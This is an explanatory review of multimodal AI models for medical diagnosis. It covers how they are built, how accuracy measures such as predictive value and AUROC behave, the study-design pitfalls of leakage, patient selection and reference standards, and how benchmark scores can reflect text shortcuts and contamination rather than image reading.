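# Reliability of multimodal AI models in medical diagnosis: the evidence needed before clinical use

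## What multimodal diagnostic models are and how their accuracy is measured

A multimodal diagnostic model is an AI system that takes in two or more kinds of patient data, such as images, written reports, laboratory values and clinical history, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Each kind of data is called a modality. Doctors already combine modalities. A radiologist reading an X-ray normally knows why a colleague ordered it and what the previous one showed, whereas an image-only model receives only the X-ray.

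Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department two hours after a sudden pain in her chest. Her chest X-ray looks clear, and her first blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, is normal. A radiology report from last year mentions a slightly widened aorta, the main artery out of the heart. The triage nurse's notes record high blood pressure and pain spreading to the back. The patient could be having a heart attack so recent that her troponin has not risen yet. She could also have a strained muscle, or an aortic dissection, a tear in the artery's wall that can kill within hours and that a normal troponin does not exclude. No single item is enough for a diagnosis, though the old report and the nurse's notes together are more worrying than either alone.

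Patients with chest pain receive a wide range of diagnoses. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,302 chest-pain visits to one Boston hospital, all by patients who were then admitted. The 94 most common diagnoses accounted for half of the visits.

Developers have built two kinds of multimodal diagnostic models. Fusion models output a probability for a diagnosis chosen in advance, while vision-language models answer in text.

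### Fusion models

To build a fusion model, developers collect records of past patients whose diagnosis is settled and train a network on them to output the probability of one or a few diagnoses. They fix the inputs beforehand, such as one X-ray, one troponin value and the patient's age. The troponin value is already a number, but separate encoders have to convert the X-ray and any text. An encoder is a neural network that condenses raw data into a list of numeric features. Fusion models differ mainly in the stage at which they combine these features.

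*Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* defines early fusion as joining the raw data or the extracted features and training a single model on the result. For the woman with chest pain, the model's input would be one row of numbers, perhaps several hundred from the image, followed by her troponin and her age. The design is simple, but it needs every value in the row. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, adds that it works poorly when features are on different scales or when the scan and the blood test were taken at different times.

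In late fusion, a separate model makes a prediction from each modality, and a final step combines the predictions. If the X-ray model puts the risk of dissection at 0.10, the blood-test model at 0.05 and the history model at 0.40, a plain average gives 0.18. This calculation is easy to audit and still works to some extent when one of the three predictions is missing. But it cannot account for the fact that a clear X-ray is weak reassurance for a patient with this history.

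Márton Kolossváry of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues used something close to late fusion for patients with chest pain. They trained a network on the X-rays of 23,005 patients, then added its prediction to a model that already used age, sex and blood results. The Radiological Society of North America described the work in a 2023 press release, *Researchers Use AI to Triage Patients with Chest Pain*.

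Intermediate fusion lets the modalities interact inside the network. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) describes a model that does this. One image encoder handles frontal X-rays and another handles side views. A text encoder pretrained on medical writing processes the reason for the scan and, separately, the vital signs from triage. The model tags each feature with its source and feeds them all as one sequence into a transformer, a type of network in which every element of a sequence can influence how the network represents the others. A high temperature can therefore change how much a hazy patch at the base of the lung counts towards pneumonia. The model outputs a score for each of 26 chest labels.

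### Vision-language models

A vision-language model extends a language model, a network trained to continue text, so that it can also take in images. One example is MedGemma, an open medical model that Google built on its general-purpose model, Gemma 3. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes step by step how Gemma 3 processes images.

The software resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square. An encoder turns each patch into features. Averaging the features of neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 sets of features. Each set is then converted to the same format as a token, the word fragment in which a language model processes text. These 256 visual tokens go into the prompt with the typed words, and the model generates its answer from the whole sequence.

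Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels on an image that resizing has probably already shrunk. That seems coarse for a finding as thin as the edge of a collapsed lung, although many medical image tasks worked reasonably well at half the resolution, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The make-up of the training data may matter more than resolution. Google's developers tuned the encoder on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, of which 32.6 million were patches of microscope slides and about 231,000 were chest X-rays with reports.

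The woman's troponin result, old report and history don't need their own encoders, because someone can paste them in as text. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives an input limit of 128,000 tokens and lists text as the only output. The model can therefore return a ranked list of diagnoses, a draft report or a reply to a question, without being limited to a fixed set of answers. This is useful for chest pain because the fifteen most common diagnoses in the Boston records covered only about a third of visits. A fusion model with only those fifteen outputs would have had no right answer for the rest.

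Free-text answers also make a model harder to score. "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" mean the same kind of heart attack, but a program that matches words would mark one of them wrong. Wu and colleagues had another language model grade the answers on a five-point scale, which they adjusted until the grades resembled a physician's. If a vision-language model writes "80% likely", that figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nobody should treat it as a probability before comparing it with outcomes.

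Google does not offer MedGemma as a finished diagnostic tool. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, write that the model's outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" and that developers must validate and adapt it for each use.

### Why more inputs should help, and how they go wrong

Modalities are combined because they measure different things. In a suspected heart attack, the electrocardiogram (ECG) reflects the heart's electrical behaviour, troponin reflects injury to its cells and a CT scan shows the state of the arteries. An algorithm that uses only the ECG can detect major, obvious heart attacks with high accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that it detects subtler ones much better when troponin is added. Adding a second modality gains little when it carries the same information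 as the first.

Each added input may be missing for some patients. Sloan and colleagues used placeholders for missing vital signs or a missing reason for the scan, both in training and in use, so the network had at least been trained on incomplete records. But data are rarely missing at random. A doctor who is not worried about the heart may never order a troponin test, so the missing result reflects the doctor's opinion, and a model can learn to rely on that.

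Some inputs may also not exist yet when the model is needed. Some published chest X-ray models take the radiologist's report as an input, and Sloan and colleagues object that nobody has written that report when the image first needs interpreting. Alfattni classes using a final report to predict the diagnosis from the same examination as leakage, meaning that the input gives away the answer. For the woman with chest pain, last year's report is a fair input but today's is not.

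Inputs can also disagree, as her normal troponin and alarming history do. Wu and colleagues ran ten models on 400 of their Boston cases, letting each model order tests one at a time before committing to a diagnosis. Given text inputs, each model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses, such as heart attack, aortic dissection and a clot in the lung. A common reasoning error was to let one test value decide the case. Models that missed a heart attack had typically looked at about one of three available troponin results. When the troponin was negative, models often ruled out a heart problem altogether, or never ordered the CT scan that would have revealed a dissection. Choosing tests better would not have prevented all of these failures, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed when given the complete record at once.

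These were open-weight models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial systems may well do better. The four emergency physicians who reviewed the same cases missed 33.6% of the time-critical diagnoses, but they read machine-translated records from a foreign health system, so their results are only roughly comparable with the models' results.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

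The usual measures of accuracy all come from sorting patients into four groups, according to whether they have the disease and whether the model flags them. For example, a model might flag some of 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have the disease and 700 are "healthy", meaning only that they do not have this disease.

| | Ill (300) | Healthy (700) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 270 true positives | 70 false positives | 340 |
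| Model clears the patient | 30 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 660 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. A model that flags 270 of 300 ill patients and clears 630 of 700 healthy ones has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Both figures are estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for this sensitivity runs from about 0.86 to 0.93. The interval would be wider if the test included fewer ill patients.

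A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. In this example, it is 270 of 340, or 79%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are healthy, which is 630 of 660, or 95%.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one column of the table, so in principle they stay put when the proportion of ill patients changes. Predictive value does not. If *p* is the proportion who are ill:

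positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

According to RSNA, fewer than 8% of patients with acute chest pain turn out to have one of the three major cardiovascular causes. If *p* is 0.08 and the model is unchanged, 80 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The model catches 72 of them but also flags 92 of the 920 healthy patients, so its positive predictive value drops to 44% and most alarms are false. A value of 79% from a test set in which 30% of patients were ill is therefore of little use for predicting the value in an emergency department where 8% are.

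### AUROC and what it leaves out

The table applies to a single threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the disease but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.5 for a test that carries no information and 1 for a perfect test.

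The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, according to *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. With 300 ill and 700 healthy patients, there are 210,000 such pairs. The AUROC is the number of pairs in which the ill patient scores higher, plus half the number of ties, divided by 210,000.

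AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing models, and studies of fusion models usually report it. It suits vision-language models less well because yes-or-no answers give only one point on the ROC curve. Drawing the rest of the curve requires a graded score, such as the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs.

For the same reason, AUROC does not show how a model performs at the threshold a hospital would use. Many different curves pass through the point where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and the areas under them range from 0.81 to 0.99. In an emergency department, the part of the curve that matters is usually the high-sensitivity end, where the model misses almost nobody. If the scores of ill and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, a model with the results in the table above has an AUROC of about 0.965, which looks excellent.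 At a sensitivity of 0.99, that model catches 297 of the 300 ill patients, but false alarms rise from 70 to about 285.

Kolossváry's group reported that, at 99% sensitivity, their X-ray model would have let doctors defer further testing in 14% of patients, against 2% for a model that used only age, sex and blood results. These figures come from old records of patients who had all gone on to further tests, so the share who could defer testing could be different in an ordinary waiting room.

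AUROC also does not depend on how common the disease is, so the model whose alarms were 79% correct in one setting and 44% correct in the other has the same AUROC in both. It does not measure calibration either, which is whether the predicted probabilities match patients' actual risks. Halving every probability a model outputs leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a patient correctly given a 40% risk would now be given 20%. Neither AUROC nor calibration accounts for how much harm a missed dissection does compared with an unnecessary scan, but net benefit does.

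### The order of evidence

An accuracy figure means something only together with the kind of test that produced it. Alfattni proposes a staged pathway for radiology models that runs from stored data to monitoring after release. With benchmarks placed in front, the steps before release are these:

1. Benchmark. Researchers score the model on a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers. A good score shows that the model can produce the right answer when someone else has already selected and tidied the information.
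2. Retrospective test. They run it on the stored records of real patients, with the gaps and contradictions left in, and check that every input existed at the moment of the decision.
3. Other hospitals. The same finished model goes to places that supplied none of its training data, where the scanners, the patients and the style of the notes all differ. Many of the regularities a model picks up at one hospital do not hold at the next.
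4. Clinicians using the model. Doctors diagnose cases with and without it. An accurate model can still fail here, if doctors ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.
5. Patients in routine care. The model runs on people as they arrive, at first perhaps with its output hidden from staff, and then in a controlled comparison with usual care. Only the comparison can show whether acting on the output does patients any good.

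Each step costs more than the one before, and the later ones expose patients to the model's mistakes, so it makes sense to take them in order. Few models have progressed far. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that a review of more than 500 medical AI studies found that 5% used real patient data. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) found no prospective evaluation in any of 177 multimodal studies.

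## Defining the diagnostic task, the test patients and the correct diagnosis

Any test of a diagnostic model must begin with a claim specific enough that the model could fail to meet it. "The model detects aortic dissection with 93% accuracy" is too vague because it does not specify the patients, the decision the doctor faces or the test results available at that point.

Researchers who review prediction models organise such claims under the acronym PICOTS: population, index model (the one under test), comparator, outcome, timing and setting, along with the intended use. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, used it to plan a systematic review of the field. For the woman with sudden chest pain and a clear X-ray, a complete claim might read:

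> The model estimates the probability of aortic dissection in adults who come to a general hospital's emergency department with new chest pain and whose first ECG shows no obvious heart attack. It makes the estimate as soon as the first troponin result arrives, using the triage notes, vital signs, ECG, chest X-ray, troponin value and any records from before the visit. The doctor uses the estimate to decide whether to order a CT scan of the aorta. With the model, the department misses fewer dissections without ordering more scans.

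This population includes everyone with strained muscles or indigestion. The comparison is with the department as it works today, where doctors can consult decision rules, textbooks and each other.

Timing determines which inputs are fair, and one patient can pose several different tasks within a day:

| Moment | What exists by then | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, minutes after arrival | Complaint, age, vital signs, old records | How soon a doctor must see her |
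| First results, about an hour in | Also the ECG, X-ray image and first troponin | CT scan, more blood tests or home |
| Admission, several hours in | Also repeat troponin, CT report and doctors' notes | Which ward and which treatment |

A high score at admission is weak evidence of accuracy at triage. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston therefore graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports.

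The outcome also needs defining. Of the 18 studies in Eauchai and colleagues' review, 16 scored a single correct diagnosis. But the doctor treating the woman with chest pain mainly needs dissection to be on the list of possibilities (the differential diagnosis) while there is still time to scan her. In a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at producing the differential.

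Scores can therefore differ even when the cases come from the same source. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 302 difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model received a summary of each case and offered ten candidate diagnoses. Microsoft's researchers used cases from the same series, but their system had to gather the facts itself and commit to one answer, so the two accuracy figures measure different things.

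### Inputs that contain the answer

The most obvious form of leakage is a radiology report from the same examination, but the answer can also appear in the reason given for a scan ("known dissection, follow-up"), in the discharge summary, or in billing codes that staff add after the patient has gone home. An evaluator can catch much of this by comparing each input's time stamp with the time of the decision. It is also a warning sign if a model does almost as well without the images on a task for which radiologists need them. If that happens, an evaluator should read the text to look for the answer.

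Whether an input counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. EXACT-Net, a system in Eauchai and colleagues' review, marks lung tumours on scans. An image network proposes every suspicious region, a language model identifies the lobe containing the tumour from the patient's record, and the system discards the candidates outside that lobe. Accuracy on ten patients was 70% with the record and 20% without it. But if the record names the lobe, a clinician has presumably found the tumour already. Using the record is appropriate for outlining a known tumour before radiotherapy, but it would make the comparison almost worthless as evidence that the system can find tumours nobody has noticed.

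A test order also reveals the doctor's suspicion, a less visible leak that can account for much of a model's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot in the lung, and that doctors order a D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A model given only whether the test was ordered, and not its result, would have a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.85, all of it due to the doctors' judgement.

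Evaluators can test whether a diagnostic model relies on doctors' suspicions by training a second model only on which tests were ordered, without the results. If the second model performs nearly as well as the full model, the full model may be relying on those suspicions. Such a model would have little information to use at triage, before any tests are ordered, and could also fail at a hospital that runs the same tests on every patient.

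### What counts as the correct diagnosis

The reference standard is the method that fixes the correct diagnosis, and any error in it becomes an error in the model's score. It should not use the same data that the model receives as input. For example, doctors define a heart attack partly by a rise or fall in troponin over several hours, so a model that receives the whole series of results is guaranteed some agreement with the final diagnosis. Predicting that diagnosis from the first value is a much fairer test, because the later values do not exist when the doctor has to decide.

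Developers commonly label chest X-ray datasets by running software over the radiologists' reports. A high score then means that the model agrees with what the radiologists wrote, and a disease they overlooked counts as absent. For aortic dissection, a better standard would be a CT scan of the aorta or the findings at surgery, with a follow-up call some weeks later for patients who had neither. Whoever assigns the diagnosis should not know the model's output.

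In many studies, only some patients get the best available test. One study in the review tried to detect coronary artery disease from retinal images in 383 people, all of whom had undergone coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Doctors do not usually order angiography without a reason, so the study's results may not apply to people without symptoms, who would be the obvious users of a quick eye scan.

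Studies of stored records often use the hospital's discharge diagnosis as the correct one. This diagnosis costs little to obtain and is usually right, but if the doctors mistook a dissection for muscle strain and sent the patient home, a model that suspected dissection is marked wrong. The treating team would also score 100% by definition, so researchers have to compare the model with other doctors, who know the patient only from the file.

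### How researchers chose the patients

The safest way to choose test patients is to include everyone who meets the entry criteria, in the order they arrived (a consecutive series). A random sample of the same people is about as good. Hand-picked cases tend to leave out patients with vague symptoms, blurred images, two diseases at once or no disease. Signs of hand-picking include no report of how many patients the researchers considered, or a disease that is far more common in the test set than in any clinic.

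A consecutive series must be very large to include enough patients with a rare disease. If one chest-pain patient in 500 had a dissection, a hospital would need records of 50,000 patients to test the model on 100 dissections. A reasonable compromise is to include every dissection over several years and a random sample of the other chest-pain patients from the same department. Sensitivity and specificity are still usable, and the positive predictive value can be recalculated for the true proportion of patients with dissections. Taking the comparison group from elsewhere, such as healthy volunteers, would distort the estimates.

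Eauchai and colleagues' review, published in June 2026, gives an idea of how often researchers take shortcuts. From 11,026 bibliographic records, the reviewers found 18 studies that had tested a model on both images and text from real adult patients. Only three had extracted the text directly from health records. Physicians had selected the 40 patients in a study of eye disease and the 60 in a study of brain MRI. In a study of 53 people with one of two kinds of brain tumour, the models received selected slices from the scans, so a person had already done part of the diagnostic work. A model for detecting depression learnt to tell patients from healthy volunteers, which is easier than telling them from people who are exhausted, grieving or physically ill.

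Many of the 18 studies had very small samples. Six had 40 to 60 patients, one had 20 and one had 10. The eye study had 40 patients, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, diagnosed 27 of them correctly (67.5%) with the clinical context and 19 (47.5%) without it. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 52% to 80%.

In all six studies that compared a multimodal model with an image-only or text-only model, the multimodal model performed better. This is reasonable evidence that extra information tends to help, but it doesn't establish how much, partly because EXACT-Net is one of the six. The studies were also too different for the reviewers to pool their results, and journals may be less likely to publish a comparison in which the added modality made no difference.

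Comparisons with physicians gave conflicting results. In two studies, ChatGPT models scored slightly lower than the doctors. In the brain tumour study, three models scored between 18.9% and 52.8%, while a radiologist scored 79.2% and a neuroradiologist 92.5%. A fourth study tested doctors with and without the help of a model called EyeFM, but did not test whether the model can replace them.

The choice of doctors for comparison can explain part of such disagreements. A 45-patient study of emergency abdominal scans used radiology residents, who are still in training, and matching them means less than matching a neuroradiologist in the same hospital.

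Eauchai and colleagues rated the risk of bias in model evaluation as high in 13 of the 18 studies, unclear in two and low in three. Small samples and the lack of external validation were among the main reasons. The commercial models in these studies, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Current models would probably score higher, but testing them on the same 53 patients and selected slices would not fix the design problems.

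### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has had some of the most striking results in comparisons with doctors. Its developers set out to avoid the common fault of using case summaries that contain everything relevant and nothing else. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

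*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct.

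MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays the roles of a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one monitors the cost and one checks the panel's work.

The researchers took the 304 cases consecutively in order of publication, but the journal's editors had already chosen them for being difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure specificity or estimate how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary clinic.

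Missing tests were a problem here too, because in early trials the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" for any test that the published case did not mention. This hinted that the real doctors had not pursued that line of investigation. The researchers changed the Gatekeeper to generate a plausible fictional result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses, real and fictional, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it generates a result, so its fictional results could fit the true disease slightly better than real ones would, and reviewers checking one response at a time might not notice.

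The Gatekeeper answers in words, so an order for a CT scan returns a description of the findings that a specialist has already drawn from the image. Neither MAI-DxO nor the doctors in the 2025 study had to interpret a scan. The results are evidence about gathering and weighing findings, but they don't measure how well a vision-language model reads images.

The comparison group was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because they could have found the answers online. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and got 19.9% right. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% right.

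The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO's 80% score covers all 304. This difference probably did not favor MAI-DxO, since the AI models tended to do better on the 56. With a simple prompt, o3 alone scored 78.6%, so most of the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors came from the underlying model. The simulated panel helped mainly by cutting the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to about $2,400 per case.

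*Science* published the journal version, in which the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), an article on the news site ummid.com, quotes its abstract. The system now scored 83.2% on the journal cases and the generalist physicians 36.1%, hence the phrase "more than twice as accurate". The researchers had also added 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department visits. All of these patients were later admitted to the hospital.

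The AI's advantage over doctors shrank from fourfold to just over twofold mainly because these doctors could consult references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36% on the journal cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, doctors without references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
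| 2026, journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Without references, the doctors scored almost the same as in 2025. Access to references, which working doctors normally have, raised their score by more than half. The gap was even smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to what a generalist sees every day.

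Even the 36% comes from generalists working alone on cases that many of them would have referred to a specialist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the proper comparison is an individual physician or a whole hospital team. I think the comparator should depend on the setting in which the system is claimed to work. If the system is for a rural clinic with no specialist nearby, a lone generalist with a web browser is the right comparator, but that comparator is too weak for a teaching hospital.

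### Real patients chosen at random

The Harvard and Beth Israel researchers who graded diagnoses at three moments compared second opinions from an AI model and from human experts on randomly selected emergency patients, according to the abstract that MedicalBrief reproduces. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that they took the data directly from the health records without preprocessing. Random selection meant that nobody chose patients for being interesting cases, and using unprocessed records kept the gaps and untidy notes in.

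Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1-preview gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%. The sample had only 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, so the difference is about nine people. The model is also old by now.

Wu and colleagues' Boston chest-pain cases also came from stored hospital records, and the physicians' rate of missed emergencies fell within the range of the ten models. Together, these studies suggest that AI's advantage over doctors is larger on famous diagnostic puzzles than on ordinary patients. The evidence is weak because the models, doctors and scoring differed between studies, but it is enough reason not to apply a ratio from journal cases to an emergency department.

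None of these emergency studies covers a consecutive series of hospital inpatients, who often have several illnesses at once and whose records grow daily. They also provide little evidence about patients sent home from the emergency department, because Microsoft's emergency set and Wu and colleagues' cases include only admitted patients.

### What the checklists require

Three checklists deal with most of these faults. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for papers that develop or evaluate a prediction model, and STARD-AI (2025) is for papers on the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests. PROBAST+AI (2025), which Eauchai and colleagues used, helps readers judge how far a prediction study's design could have biased its results.

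TRIPOD+AI has reporting items on the target population, the model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users. STARD-AI has a similar item on the test's intended use and clinical role. Without these details, readers can't tell which inputs were fair to give the model.

STARD-AI covers patient selection in most detail. It calls for authors to state whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and to include a diagram of how many entered and dropped out. Authors should also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had. That last item would reveal whether a depression study had used healthy volunteers as its comparison group.

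PROBAST+AI has the most useful question about leakage, which is whether all the inputs were available when someone would use the model. TRIPOD+AI helps a reader answer it by requiring authors to define each input and say how and when they measured it. Neither checklist fully solves the problem of tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected a diagnosis. A troponin value, for example, may have been available at the right moment and still reflect the doctor's opinion.

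PROBAST+AI also covers whether the reference standard excluded the model's inputs and whether its assessors were unaware of them. Authors who follow STARD-AI explain why they chose the standard, what its assessors knew and how much time passed between the model's test and the standard. The interval matters for the woman with chest pain because her aorta could tear after a correct negative result.

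A study can be well reported but poorly designed. A paper that states that physicians hand-picked its 40 patients can satisfy STARD-AI on that point, but the selection should still count against it under PROBAST+AI. All three checklists also deal mainly with comparing a model with the reference standard, and are less help in judging whether the human comparator was weak. An evaluator has to find out separately who the doctors were, whether they would normally handle such cases and what they were allowed to look up.

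## What medical benchmark scores do and do not show

A benchmark is the easiest way to test a diagnostic model, because anyone can score a new model on it within hours and compare its score with those of earlier models. The questions may describe real patients, but the people who made the benchmark chose what to ask, which images to show and, usually, which answers to offer. These choices can let a model score well without using the images.

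### How researchers build a benchmark

The material comes from medical journals, teaching collections, exam papers or hospital archives. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, describe how they built a benchmark of difficult cases:

1. They collected ten years of consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the *National Medical Journal of China*.
2. From each report they took the patient's history, the examination findings, the images and the test results, and left out the final diagnosis.
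3. They dropped cases with unreadable images and cases in which a clinician could not confirm the diagnosis from the evidence provided. This left 452.
4. The published diagnosis became the correct answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed similar diseases as wrong options.
5. They searched for patterns that gave the correct option away and removed them. Clinicians then checked that the evidence ruled out every wrong option.

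Even this careful procedure changes the task. The case of the woman with chest pain would have failed step 3 two hours after her pain began, because her results did not yet settle the diagnosis.

Other benchmarks are much larger and simpler. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray examinations. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mirage* as the largest benchmark for questions about chest X-rays. The usual score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Random guessing scores 20% on average on questions with five options and 50% on yes-or-no questions.

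### Ways to answer without the image

The wording of a question often contains part of the answer, because people ask about what an image shows. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" reveals that there is a fracture, probably of a rib. A longer description can be enough to answer the question without the image. The triage notes on the woman with chest pain would make many doctors suspect dissection before they saw any image.

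Wrong options in a multiple-choice exam can be too easy to tell from the right one. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a crude rule on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always picking the longest option gave the right answer to 290 of 839 questions, or 34.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Exam writers probably lengthen the correct answer by adding qualifications that make it defensible. This rule does not seem to explain how well AI models did on the same exams. The best of them scored 94.8%, and García-Hidalgo found no clear link between such surface features and the questions the models got right.

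A model can also raise its score by favoring common answers. If 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer "no", a program that always outputs "no" scores 70%. Language models similarly learn from their training text, with fair accuracy, which diagnosis usually goes with a patient's age, habits and complaint.

The fourth problem is contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Journals and universities put many benchmark cases on the public web, where developers gather much of their training text. When Asadi and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3 Pro the name of the benchmark it was answering, its accuracy rose on both benchmarks they tried. This is a sign of contamination, though the name may have helped the model recall only the kind of answer the benchmark tends to have, rather than particular questions.

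Researchers measured such text shortcuts in general image-question benchmarks as early as 2016, according to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026). They persist partly because of how developers train the models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives the argument in mathematical form. Let *q* be the question, *v* the image and *a* the answer. A model that ignores the image can at best learn *p*(*a* | *q*), the probability of each answer given the question alone. A model that uses the image can learn *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*). The difference between the lowest training errors the two can reach equals the information that the image adds once the question is known:

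lowest error without the image − lowest error with the image = information the image adds to the question

When most answers can be inferred from the questions alone, a model does almost as well in training if it ignores the image. For 46% of the questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This figure includes lucky guesses, since one correct answer from five models was enough. The accuracy gained from seeing the image ranged from 1 percentage point in one subject area to 77 in another.

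### Microsoft's stress tests

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six tests at Microsoft Research to find out how models reach their scores. They used six models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concentrated on multiple-choice questions from NEJM and from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. For GPT-5, the main results were these:

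| Questions | Number | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, image needed | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options shuffled | 175 | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, all four wrong options replaced | 175 | 90.9% | 20.0% |

When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell 13.3 points on NEJM but only 3.7 on JAMA. Gu and colleagues asked clinicians to rate several benchmarks, and the ratings help explain the difference. The clinicians judged that JAMA questions need a lot of reasoning but that most can be solved from the text, while NEJM questions need both a lot of reasoning and the images. VQA-RAD, a widely used radiology benchmark, depends on its images but needs little inference. An average score across these benchmarks would therefore be hard to interpret.

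Clinicians had agreed that each of the 175 questions required the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 66 correctly, compared with about 35 expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well as GPT-5. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. The scoring counts that as a mistake, although a doctor should also decline to make a diagnosis when a needed X-ray is missing.

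Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options to check whether the models had learnt answer positions, such as "the answer is C". After the shuffle, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image. This is weak evidence that it had learnt positions, because it also answered eight more correctly with the image, a change they attribute partly to random variation. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini without the image did not change.

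In a more revealing test, the researchers replaced the wrong options one by one with options from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell at each step and reached 20%, the level of chance, when all four were new. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so the model's earlier advantage must have come from the original set of options. The model may have been trained on that set, or the wrong options may have pointed to the right one, for example because they were all closely related to it. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

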